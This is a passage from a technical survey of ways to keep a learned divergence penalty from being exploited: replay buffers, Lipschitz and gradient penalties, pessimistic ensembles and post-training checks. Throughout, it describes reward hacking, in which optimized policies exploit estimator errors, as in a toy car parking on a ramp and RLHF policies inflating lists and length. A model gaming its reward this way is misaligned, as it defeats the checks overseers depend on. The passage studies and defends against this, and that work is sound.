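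Storing old samples and training on them again, known as replay, breaks the cycle. If the discriminator learns equally from all past rounds, the car stops in rounds 1, 6 and 10, and the share of rounds in which it stops approaches 23%, the correct share under an exact penalty. The car still either stops for a whole round or not at all, which is one reason developers also keep policy updates small.

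Replay buffers differ in how far back they reach. Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons between teacher and student. That pool covers only 16 steps out of 748, so if an exploit returned after 50 steps, the pool would no longer contain examples from its last appearance. Damani and colleagues draw half of their samples from a recent buffer and half from one that holds a random selection from the whole run. They don't test what either buffer contributes.

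Ma and colleagues did isolate the effect of replay. They trained two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with and without the replay pool, keeping the discriminator's batch size and number of updates the same and using three random seeds for each. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. Training with replay scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The combinations share prompts and students, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be.

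In one run, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's response to a fresh one from the student. This accuracy fell below chance six times without replay and once with it. During each dip, the discriminator preferred the student's response more often than the teacher's. But accuracy averaged about 0.9 both with and without replay, so the dips were rare, and the researchers did not check whether old exploits were coming back. Replay may have helped simply by making the reward less noisy.

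Replay biases the estimate in a predictable way. If half of the "policy" samples come from earlier policies with density h, the best logit is the logarithm of (½p + ½h)/q. This is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) below the correct value, because the mixture always contains at least half of p. But the penalty can be far too high for behaviour that the policy has given up. A policy can gain little from these errors, since the underestimate is limited and falls mainly on new behaviour. If 90% of the samples were old, however, the penalty on a new exploit could be 2.3 nats too low.

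Developers can also update the discriminator more often for each policy update, as ORPO does with its longer discriminator training. This shortens the delay before a correction, but it has the same drawbacks of extra compute and a risk of memorization. Replay gives the extra updates more varied data, so the two measures work well together.

### When both sides are wrong together

Retraining removes an exploit only if the discriminator can learn to recognize it. Otherwise training may settle at a point where the policy behaves badly and the discriminator can't detect it, and more samples from the policy won't help. Restricting the discriminator's inputs makes this more likely. Damani and colleagues' discriminator for stories receives only a description of each story, so a fault that the description omits will never affect the reward.

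Such a point looks like success during training, because the discriminator's accuracy is close to chance and the reward is high. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a discriminator that learns to score step-by-step solutions and trains for 250 warm-up steps before the policy starts training. On a broad set of science questions, the learned reward sometimes rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, with no lasting improvement in correct answers. This was more common when the discriminator scored every token than when it scored only the end of a solution.

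On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 38.4% accuracy when the discriminator scored every token, compared with 85.8% when it scored only the last token and 70.1% with plain imitation of the same demonstrations. Both discriminators kept learning throughout. The one that scored every token was still informative, since choosing the solution it rated highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. So it had probably not lost the ability to tell good solutions from bad. Noise in its token-by-token scores, which is the paper's explanation, seems a more likely cause of the failure.

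One response is to change how the discriminator's training examples are labeled. *Learning Reasoning Rewards* labels the policy's solution good if its final answer matches the expert's and bad otherwise. It also creates bad examples by inserting mistakes into expert solutions. Because these altered solutions keep the expert's style, the discriminator can't succeed by recognizing style alone. They also provide examples of bad reasoning after the policy has stopped producing it or has learned to hide it.

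CoRe, a method from September 2026, addresses the objection by adding low-quality real examples. These don't depend on what the policy currently does, so a discriminator that learns to score them low keeps a fixed standard of bad behaviour even when it can no longer distinguish the policy from the reference. But the standard covers only the kinds of bad behaviour found in the examples. Recordings of bad human driving would include tailgating and sudden braking, but hardly ever a car parked indefinitely on a ramp.

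## Gradient penalties and other limits on how sharply the estimate can change

Retraining corrects the discriminator only at points the policy has already visited. Developers can also limit how fast the discriminator's output changes as its input changes. An accurate estimate at one point then restricts the estimate at nearby points, including those the policy has not visited.

### What a Lipschitz bound guarantees

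A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for any two points x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × the distance between x and x′.

For a differentiable function, this means the length of the gradient never exceeds K. Suppose K is 1 and the logit is 5 at some well-estimated points. The logit must then be at least 4.9 within a distance of 0.1 of any of them. A policy can't find a small region of zero penalty close to these points, because the logit can't fall to zero within a distance of less than 5.

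A bound on the error also requires an assumption about the true log ratio d. Let x₀ be the nearest point where developers have checked the estimate, and r its distance from a new point x. The error at x is

d̂(x) − d(x) = [d̂(x) − d̂(x₀)] + [d̂(x₀) − d(x₀)] + [d(x₀) − d(x)].

If d̂ and d are both K-Lipschitz, the outer brackets are each at most Kr in size, so

|error at x| ≤ |error at x₀| + 2Kr.

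With K = 1 and an error of 0.1 at the checked point, the error at a distance of 0.5 is at most 1.1 nats. For a chi-squared penalty, the same bound means the estimated ratio can be wrong by a factor of up to e^1.1, or about 3.

The bound weakens quickly when the discriminator has many inputs. If behaviour consists of 100 independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1, the nearest of 10,000 samples is typically about 11 away, and the bound allows an error of 22 nats. Real behaviour varies in fewer independent directions, so the distances are usually smaller.

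Distance also depends on the units. The same difference in speed is 3.6 times as large in kilometres per hour as in metres per second, so the logit can change 3.6 times as much. Orsini and colleagues found that in some environments the effect of a regularizer depended strongly on how they normalized the discriminator's inputs.

### Penalizing the gradient

The best-known gradient penalty comes from image generation. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, train a generator against a "critic", a discriminator that gives each image an unbounded score f. Each critic update includes these steps:

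1. Draw a real image, a generated image and a random number ε between 0 and 1.
2. Blend the two images into x̂ = ε × real + (1 − ε) × generated.
3. Compute the gradient of the critic's score with respect to x̂.
4. Add η(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)² to the critic's loss, which is otherwise its average score on generated images minus its average score on real ones.

Here η sets the strength of the gradient penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues used η = 10 and five critic updates per generator update. They applied the penalty to blended images because the best 1-Lipschitz critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join optimally matched real and generated images. The method pairs images at random because finding the optimal matching would itself be hard.

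This penalty also pushes up slopes that are below 1. A one-sided version, max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)², penalizes only slopes above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests, while *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reports that the one-sided version trains more stably and is less sensitive to η. The one-sided version suits a divergence penalty better because the correct log ratio is flat when the policy matches the reference, and a two-sided penalty would push the logit to slope.

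An unwanted slope can also keep training from settling. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a minimal example in which all the data lie at 0, the generator puts all its output at θ, and the discriminator's logit is ψx. Without regularization, the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. In the limit of very small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the two parameters circle forever. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) explains that the two-sided penalty doesn't prevent this because it still encourages a non-zero slope once the generator is optimal.

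Mescheder and colleagues propose a zero-centred penalty instead:

R₁ = (η/2) × reference average of ‖∇d̂(x)‖².

A variant, R₂, averages over the generator's samples. In the minimal example, both penalties equal ηψ²/2, which pulls the slope ψ towards zero, so the parameters spiral in to the solution. For more general generators, the convergence proof covers only training that starts close to the solution, and it assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. A policy trained on a proxy reward is supposed to differ from the reference, so the proof does not cover it.

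### Normalizing the weights

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limit the slope through the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the largest singular value of W, written σ(W), is the most that W can stretch any vector. Spectral normalization replaces W with

W / σ(W),

so that no layer stretches anything by more than a factor of 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch distances either. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, which is now 1. To find σ(W) cheaply, the method multiplies a vector by W and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. One such step per update adds little computation.

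The limit holds at every input, but it can be much tighter than developers intend. Suppose one layer preserves the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has σ = 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 0.1. Developers can multiply the output by a fixed factor to allow steeper slopes, but they rarely know how much the layers have reduced the slope.

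### Where the limits apply

| Method | What it does to the slope | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues | Pulls it towards 1 | On lines between policy and reference samples |
| R₁ | Pulls it towards 0 | At reference samples |
| R₂ | Pulls it towards 0 | At the policy's current samples |
| Spectral normalization | Keeps it at or below 1 | Everywhere |

In the traffic example, R₁ flattens the logit around recordings of human driving, which rarely include a car parked on the ramp. It has no direct effect on the logit at the parked state, where an exploiting policy would go. Interpolation covers the lines between human driving and the policy's current behaviour, but not necessarily the region the policy will reach after its next update. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that interpolation leaves much of the input space unexamined.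 Miyato and colleagues add that the penalized region moves as the generator changes, which can destabilize training.

Even at the sampled points, the discriminator can exceed the limit if a steeper slope lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the gradient penalty. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz limit. Developers who want to rely on the error bound therefore need to measure the slope at the points the policy reaches.

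Developers also need to limit the slope of the right quantity. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) penalizes the gradient of the probability D_ref, not of the logit. The logit's slope is the slope of D_ref divided by D_ref(1 − D_ref). Limiting the slope of D_ref to 1 allows a logit slope of up to 4 when D_ref is 0.5, but about 101 when D_ref is 0.01. If developers used this logit for a KL penalty, the limit would be loosest far from the reference, where the policy could benefit most from an error.

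GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D_ref), has a slope of at most 1.01 when D_ref is 0.01. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this reward did much better than ln D_ref in their experiments because it is smooth early in training. But it is smooth at low D_ref because it is nearly flat, so it only weakly deters the policy from moving away from the reference when a proxy reward favors doing so.

### When the limit makes the penalty too low

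The error bound assumes that the true log ratio is also K-Lipschitz, which developers cannot enforce. Miyato and colleagues point out that the true log ratio's gradient can be unbounded. If that log ratio changes faster than K allows, the estimate must be wrong somewhere.

Suppose, as before, that the reference has mean 0 and the policy has mean 4, and both are normal with standard deviation 1. The true log ratio is 4x − 8. If K is 1, the logit x − 2 gives the lowest logistic loss, even with unlimited data. The estimated KL divergence is then 2 nats instead of the true 8, and the chi-squared estimate is about 11 instead of the true 8.9 million.

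The underestimate grows as the policy moves away. For a policy with mean m, the true KL divergence is m²/2, but once m exceeds 1, the best 1-Lipschitz estimate is only m/2. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 1.5 for each unit of x, λ is 1, and only the policy's mean can change. With an exact penalty, the policy stops at a mean of 1.5. With the slope limit, the penalty never rises by more than 1 per unit of x, so moving further always increases the adjusted reward, and the policy never stops, however often the discriminator is retrained to its optimum.

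In general, this happens wherever the proxy reward rises faster than λK per unit of distance. Developers can raise K, which weakens the protection against narrow pockets, or raise λ. With λ = 2, the policy would stop at 0.75, where the true log ratio has a slope of 0.75 and the limit no longer matters. So a slope limit can work if λ is large enough, but developers would need to know how steeply the proxy reward can rise.

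### Measuring a different distance

A limit on the slope can also change which distance the discriminator measures. Gulrajani and colleagues' critic is meant to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which equals

W = the largest value, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of (policy average of f − reference average of f).

A discriminator with a logistic loss approaches the same quantity when K is small. Its logits then stay near zero, where ln(1 + e^(−d̂)) is about ln 2 − d̂/2. Substituting this into the loss gives

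L ≈ 2 ln 2 − ½(policy average of d̂ − reference average of d̂),

and the lowest value a K-Lipschitz logit can reach is about 2 ln 2 − KW/2. With a large K, the lowest loss again measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In between, it measures neither exactly.

Wasserstein distance has an advantage for this purpose because it doesn't level off when the distributions stop overlapping. In the normal example, it is 4 when the policy's mean is 4 and 8 when the mean is 8. But it can be small even when the difference in behaviour matters a lot. Suppose the discriminator's only input is speed, and a car spends 40% of its time standing still in situations where human drivers would crawl at 0.5 metres per second. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite if the reference drivers never stood still.

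Even a perfect estimate of the Wasserstein distance would then do little to discourage parking on the ramp. ORPO's guarantee wouldn't apply, because it depends on chi-squared. The Wasserstein distance W gives a different guarantee. If the true reward changes by at most B per unit of distance, the policy's average true reward can be at most BW below the reference's. B is large here because the true reward changes sharply between a car that crawls but eventually arrives and one that never arrives, so the guarantee is weak.

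### Evidence from imitation learning

Blondé and colleagues found the strongest evidence for gradient penalties. They studied an off-policy form of GAIL, which trains on stored samples from earlier policies as well as new ones. It learned to control five simulated robots from ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Without a gradient penalty, the policies earned almost no reward. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly, and combining it with randomized labels for the expert's samples helped considerably more, but the policies still performed far worse than the expert. With the interpolated penalty, they came close to the expert's performance.

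In the on-policy version, which trains on the current policy's samples, policies could perform well without the penalty. They reached their best performance sooner without it on two of the five robots tested, but the penalty helped on the humanoid.

The difference may come from how off-policy methods use the reward. A second network learns to predict long-term reward, partly from its own predictions, and the policy follows that network's gradient. Blondé and colleagues argue that when the discriminator overfits the demonstrations, the reward develops narrow peaks, the predicted long-term reward then develops peaks too, and the policy overfits to those. Following the gradient may lead the policy to weaknesses that it would miss if it relied on sampled rewards.

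They also found that applying the penalty at interpolated points generally worked better than applying it at points made by adding noise to the expert's or the policy's samples. Their explanation is that the interpolated penalty makes the reward rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's. A target slope of zero did poorly unless the penalty was very weak.

Orsini and colleagues disagree that the penalty is necessary. Blondé and colleagues had used a single set of training settings, and their tasks included the four easy ones on which Orsini and colleagues needed little or no regularization. In Orsini and colleagues' much larger comparison, spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall, but gradient penalties, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and weight decay were only slightly worse. For gradient penalties, a target slope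 of 1 was slightly better than 0 in most environments, but 0 was much better for learning to hammer from human demonstrations.

The success of dropout and weight decay suggests that much of the benefit comes from preventing memorization. Blondé and colleagues reply in a later version of their paper that these methods also limit the slope indirectly. The two explanations are hard to separate with these results. Weight decay also has a drawback for a divergence penalty, because it made estimates of large log ratios worse in the video-classification experiments of Ebihara and colleagues.

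Both studies measured how well the policy performed its task, and neither included a competing proxy reward. They show that a smoother discriminator can make a reward easier to learn from, but not that it prevents estimator exploitation. To test whether it does, researchers could keep the proxy reward fixed, vary K, and compare the estimated log ratio with the true one at the points the optimized policy reaches.

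Evidence from image generation has a similar limitation. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both their method and a standard one. Of these, 147 passed a moderate threshold on an automatic measure of image quality only with their method, 42 passed with both, and none passed only with the standard method. This is strong evidence that their method is easier to train, but the method combines a new loss with the gradient penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

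### Limits combined with a task reward

Motion-control systems combine a discriminator with a task reward. In the *AMP* ablation, removing the zero-centred gradient penalty made training fluctuate widely and slowed learning. But the penalty does not guarantee steady progress. Diwan and colleagues show an AMP walking policy whose performance fluctuated throughout training and had deteriorated by 16 million samples.

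Developers still use this penalty. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reference motions when training a humanoid robot to recover from pushes. In simulation, the robot stayed upright in 91.4% of trials, compared with 73.4% for AMP. The ablations vary the discriminator's inputs and the number of time steps it receives, but not the gradient penalty, so the improvement is not evidence that the penalty helps. A hard push also moves the robot away from the reference motions, and R₁ has the least direct effect there.

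Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, use a Lipschitz-limited critic against a problem closer to reward hacking. In offline optimization, an algorithm searches for designs that score well under a learned model without testing any of them during the search, so it can settle on designs that the model overrates. Their "source critic" learns to distinguish the original dataset from the proposed designs, and the algorithm penalizes designs that the critic scores below the dataset's average score. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, this penalty cannot exceed the design's average distance from the dataset.

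The algorithm also adjusts the penalty's weight during the search, which could prevent a runaway like the one in the normal example, where any λ below 1.5 was too small. Source-critic regularization combined with Bayesian optimization, a standard search method, outperformed existing methods on a set of design tasks. This result is encouraging for the approach as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the slope limit contributed.

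## Ensembles and independent checks of the estimate

Besides limiting the slope of a single discriminator, developers can train several. If the penalty combines their estimates, the policy gains only where the combined estimate is too low. Developers can also keep one discriminator out of the policy's training and use it afterwards to check the penalty that the policy trained on.

### Taking the highest penalty

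The members of an ensemble tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to disagree where they extrapolate. How developers should combine them depends on which error the policy can exploit. With reward models, that error is an overestimate, so a cautious developer uses the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. With a penalty, it is an underestimate, so the cautious choice is the highest value,

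penalty = max(d̂₁, …, d̂ₖ),

or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Both rules lower the adjusted reward where members disagree. Developers who reuse code written for reward models have to reverse it, because the lowest logit comes from the discriminator most favourable to the policy.

Suppose the true log ratio at a point is 10, and four of the five ensemble members estimate it correctly while the fifth gives 0. The mean is 8, so the one faulty member lowers the policy's penalty by 2λ. The maximum is still 10. The standard deviation is 4, so adding half a standard deviation to the mean also gives 10, but adding a full one gives 12, which is too high.

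For a chi-squared penalty, it also matters whether developers average the ensemble members' logits or their ratios. If two members give logits of 2 and 6, averaging the logits gives a ratio of 55, but averaging the ratios gives 205. Developers should measure disagreement in logits rather than probabilities, because logits of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities that differ by only 0.0025.

Pessimism also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that is harmless. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 nats too high. This excess would not change the policy if it were the same everywhere, but it is larger where the members disagree more, as they tend to on unfamiliar behaviour. Developers would add a limit on the error to the penalty if they knew it. In effect, they use the spread instead, but the spread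 can be small even when the error is large.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of five ensemble members underestimates the penalty at a given point with probability 0.2. The maximum of their estimates is too low only if all five are too low. If their errors are independent, this has probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which is about three points in 10,000, and a strong optimizer may still find them. If the members always err together, the probability is still 0.2, or about 2,000 points in 10,000.

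Real ensembles lie in between. If every member is wrong on the same 1% of points for the same reason and the other errors are independent, about 103 of the 10,000 points are exposed with five members, and about 100 with more than five.

Discriminators trained on the same reference sample can make the same errors. In an earlier example, a behaviour expected once in a reference sample of 1,000 appeared four times by chance, which made its log ratio 1.39 nats too low. Five networks trained on that sample with different random seeds could all learn this error. Developers can instead train each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the original with replacement, so that the count varies. Even then, the chance that at least one of the five samples contains the behaviour no more than once is only 38%. No bootstrap sample can contain a behaviour that is missing from the original.

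Ensemble members can also share the limits of their architecture and training. If bounded activations keep every member's logit below 3, the maximum across the ensemble is also below 3. When the policy and reference samples are separable, members trained for the same length of time may give similar estimates that are all far too low.

Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, separate these two kinds of error. "Uncertainty" is what more data would reduce, while "mismodeling" is a mismatch that remains however much data there is. They write the log ratio as a weighted sum of network outputs,

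d̂(x) = a₁f₁(x) + … + aₖfₖ(x),

and derive confidence intervals for the ratio from the uncertainty in the weights, which developers can fit on data that the networks did not train on. A developer could use the upper end of the interval as the penalty. But the intervals assume that some choice of weights gives the true ratio exactly, so they don't cover mismodeling.

### Evidence from reward models

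Most experiments with pessimistic ensembles concern reward models for language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward and also supplied the preference labels. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

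In one test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble selected the one it scored highest. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score overoptimized the estimated reward and lowered the true reward, but the two pessimistic rules did not. All three rules improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% without noise.

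Reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five ensemble members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. One would expect this if the policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some members overrated.

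The set-up favoured ensembles. The labels came from the same model that judged the results, so apart from the random flips, they contained no bias for the members to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But on the two of their three tasks that used human preference labels, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

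That diversity helped when the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries. The summaries picked by an ensemble from different pretraining runs beat the reference model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

All the ensemble's members shared other errors. When a policy was trained on the ensemble to give helpful answers, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, where optimization takes the policy.

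The two papers differ on how much pessimism helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between the rules. The mean usually did best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. The more cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on one summarization task. Pessimism may therefore matter most when individual members are erratic, as they probably were with Coste and colleagues' noisy labels.

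Outputs are easier to compare across an ensemble of discriminators than across an ensemble of reward models. Preference data determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so developers must fix that constant before the minimum across reward models is meaningful. A discriminator's logit has a definite zero, so developers only need to correct each discriminator for its ratio of policy to reference samples before taking the maximum.

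In their language-model task, Liu and colleagues included a baseline reward ensemble that averaged five small reward models differing only in their fine-tuning seed. The resulting policy had the highest proxy reward of all the methods, but its true reward was 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference and 16.51 for ORPO.

But this ensemble was not pessimistic, and its members shared a pretraining run, which Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker than using separate pretraining runs. The result favours a divergence penalty over averaged rewards, but it is not evidence about ensembles of discriminators, because the task has no discriminator.

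### Dynamics models and discriminators

Offline model-based reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then trains a policy inside that model. The policy can exploit the model's prediction errors, much as it can exploit a discriminator's. Coste and colleagues note that ensembles are especially popular in model-based reinforcement learning, where developers need to know in which states the model's predictions are uncertain. They also cite a 2019 imitation method by Brantley, Sun and Henaff that uses an ensemble to estimate which behaviour the expert's policy covers.

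Dynamics modelling is closer to a divergence penalty than reward modelling is, because the problem in both is data coverage. However, developers can check a dynamics model's prediction against every recorded transition, whereas no single sample shows the correct density ratio at a point. They therefore have less opportunity to notice when all the members of a density-ratio ensemble are wrong.

Direct tests with discriminators are rare, and the closest ones concern stability. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, trained simulated characters to imitate difficult jumps, using 1, 8, 32 or 64 discriminators. With 1 or 8, the policy did not learn effectively. They chose 32 because an ensemble of 64 missed small errors in the character's pose.

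The reward is the average of the discriminators' scores, each clipped to between −1 and 1, so it gives no extra weight to the lowest score. Once every clipped score is −1, the scores are identical and no disagreement remains. The discriminators share all layers except the last. They are trained with a hinge loss, whose optimal score at a point depends only on which source is more likely there, so the scores can't provide a log ratio.

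Later imitation systems also use ensembles to stabilize training. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) trains a separate ensemble for each group of body parts. *SENSOR* (2024), a method for agents that choose their own viewpoint, updates only some of its discriminators at a time to keep them diverse, and its reward includes information about their variance. It is still an open question whether using the highest penalty from an ensemble would restrain a policy that can also gain proxy reward.

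The extra memory and computation that ensembles need push developers towards sharing layers between members, which makes shared errors more likely. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both than a reward ensemble. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that reward models with separate small adapters resisted reward hacking better than an ensemble of linear output layers.

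Particle physicists have used much larger ensembles of density-ratio classifiers. The ATLAS Collaboration trained 100 to 700 networks per ratio and used their average for its *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (2024). Its *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) uses the spread between networks trained on resampled data to assess the error due to limited training data. The ratios were accurate in the collaboration's tests, so the approach can work. But the physicists chose a reference that covers the whole region they analyse, because the estimates become unstable where the reference density is near zero. Particle collisions also don't adapt to the classifier's output, as an optimized policy can.

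### Checking the penalty after training

A discriminator outside the objective can reveal errors that the policy has exploited. One procedure is:

1. Save the trained policy and the discriminator that supplied its penalty.
2. Run the policy and the reference again, and divide the new data by whole runs into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a fresh discriminator on the training set, starting from random weights and preferably using a different architecture.
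4. On the policy's test samples, subtract the old discriminator's average logit from the fresh one's. A positive difference suggests that the old KL penalty was too low.
5. Repeat this for earlier versions of the policy, each with the discriminator in use at the time, and see whether the difference grows as the proxy reward rises.

If the difference between the learned estimate and an independent one stays constant during optimization, that suggests a bias that optimization did not amplify. A growing difference is a sign that the policy is exploiting the estimator. If the discriminator was frozen, some growth is expected because the policy has changed since then. Developers can estimate how much of the growth this change explains by training another discriminator to distinguish the current policy's outputs from those of the policy at the time of freezing.

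The earlier example of the car on the ramp shows what several checks would find. The log ratio for "stopped" was 1 nat too low, and the car ended up stopped 45% of the time, compared with 10% for human drivers.

| Check on new samples | Faulty discriminator | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit over the policy's samples (KL estimate) | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| Loss | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Policy's share of all samples showing a stopped car | 62% | 82% |
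| Average ratio over the reference | 0.72 | 1 |
| Average of 1/ratio over the policy | 1.17 | 1 |
| Time stopped, from reweighted reference samples | 23% | 45% |

The first row would settle the matter here, since a KL divergence can't be negative. The other checks have different strengths and weaknesses.

A freshly trained discriminator may repeat the old one's mistakes, especially if it has the same architecture or reference data. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar problem with reward models. They found less reward hacking when they measured it with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used a language model that had not seen those data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots, which is a reason to train the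 new discriminator from random weights.

A loss much higher on held-out test runs than on training runs reveals memorization. But the loss barely changes when the penalty is wrong. In the table, it is only 0.05 too high even though the estimate misses all of the true KL.

A discriminator is calibrated if, for example, about 62% of the samples it gives a 62% probability of coming from the policy do come from it. A discriminator that always outputs one half passes this test, and opposite errors within a group of samples can cancel. The test is also weak for large ratios. At a logit of 10, a group should contain one reference sample for every 22,000 policy samples, so the test can't distinguish a logit of 10 from one of 15 in a smaller group.

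A high correlation with the truth isn't enough either. In *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), a learned log ratio had a correlation of 0.90 with a known target but a slope of 0.725. Exact weights corrected for this, so it did no harm there. A penalty with that slope would turn a log ratio of 10 into about 7.3.

A normalization check tests whether the estimated ratio p/q averages 1 over reference samples. The exact ratio has an expected value of 1 because the sum of q × p/q over all points is the sum of p. An untrained discriminator with a logit of zero everywhere also passes, and so can an estimate that is too low at one point and too high at another. Failure is not conclusive either, since even the exact ratio usually failed in the earlier example with two normal distributions. In the traffic example, dividing all the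 ratios by 0.72 would make the check succeed, but it would only add the same 0.33 to every logit, so under a KL penalty the car would still stop too often. The reverse check averages 1/ratio over the policy's samples, so it tests the estimate where the policy spends its time. A result clearly above 1 means the ratio is too low somewhere the policy goes.

**Reweighting.** Developers weight each reference sample by its estimated ratio and compare the result with the policy's actual behaviour. *Neural simulation-based inference of the Higgs trilinear self-coupling via off-shell Higgs production* (2025) found excellent agreement in a similar test. The test covers only the features that developers choose to compare, so a comparison of highway speeds could miss the car on the ramp.

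### Rare points and exact counts

None of these checks can rule out a rare state with a huge ratio. Suppose the policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state that the reference visits once in a billion steps. The ratio there is a million, and the state adds 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.014 to the KL divergence. If the discriminator gives the state a ratio of 1, the average ratio over the reference falls from 1 to 0.999. But a sample of ordinary size typically would not include the state, so the exact ratio would average 0.999 over that sample too.

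A thousand policy samples have a 37% chance of missing the state as well. Ten thousand from each source would typically show ten visits by the policy and none by the reference. Even if developers knew the policy's share exactly, seeing no reference visits would show with 95% confidence only that the density ratio is at least about 3. A million reference samples with no visits would raise that lower bound to about 330. Having people review the runs with the highest proxy reward is often more practical, because they would recognize a car parked on a ramp without knowing the ratio.

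In small discrete environments, developers can do without a discriminator. If they know how the environment responds to each action, they can calculate the occupancy of every state by solving the equations

μ(s′) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ × the sum over s and a of μ(s)π(a|s)P(s′|s, a),

where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of then moving to s′. Multiplying μ(s) by π(a|s) gives the occupancy of each state-action pair. The result is exact even for states too rare to show up in samples.

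Counting visits is easier but leaves sampling error. In the earlier example, the policy spends 2% of its time in a state that the reference visits once every 50,000 steps. A batch of 3,000 reference steps, the size Liu and colleagues used for training in the tomato gridworld, would miss that state 94% of the time, making the estimated ratio infinite. If the state appeared once, the estimate would be about 60, compared with the true ratio of 1,000. Better estimates also did not guarantee a better policy in that gridworld, where ORPO with improved estimation had a true reward of 7.96, compared with 9.10 for the original.

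Any of these checks loses its independence once developers use it to select policies. If they train 100 versions and keep the one with the best score from the fresh discriminator, the optimizer's curse applies to that score too. They then need new runs and another discriminator for the final check.
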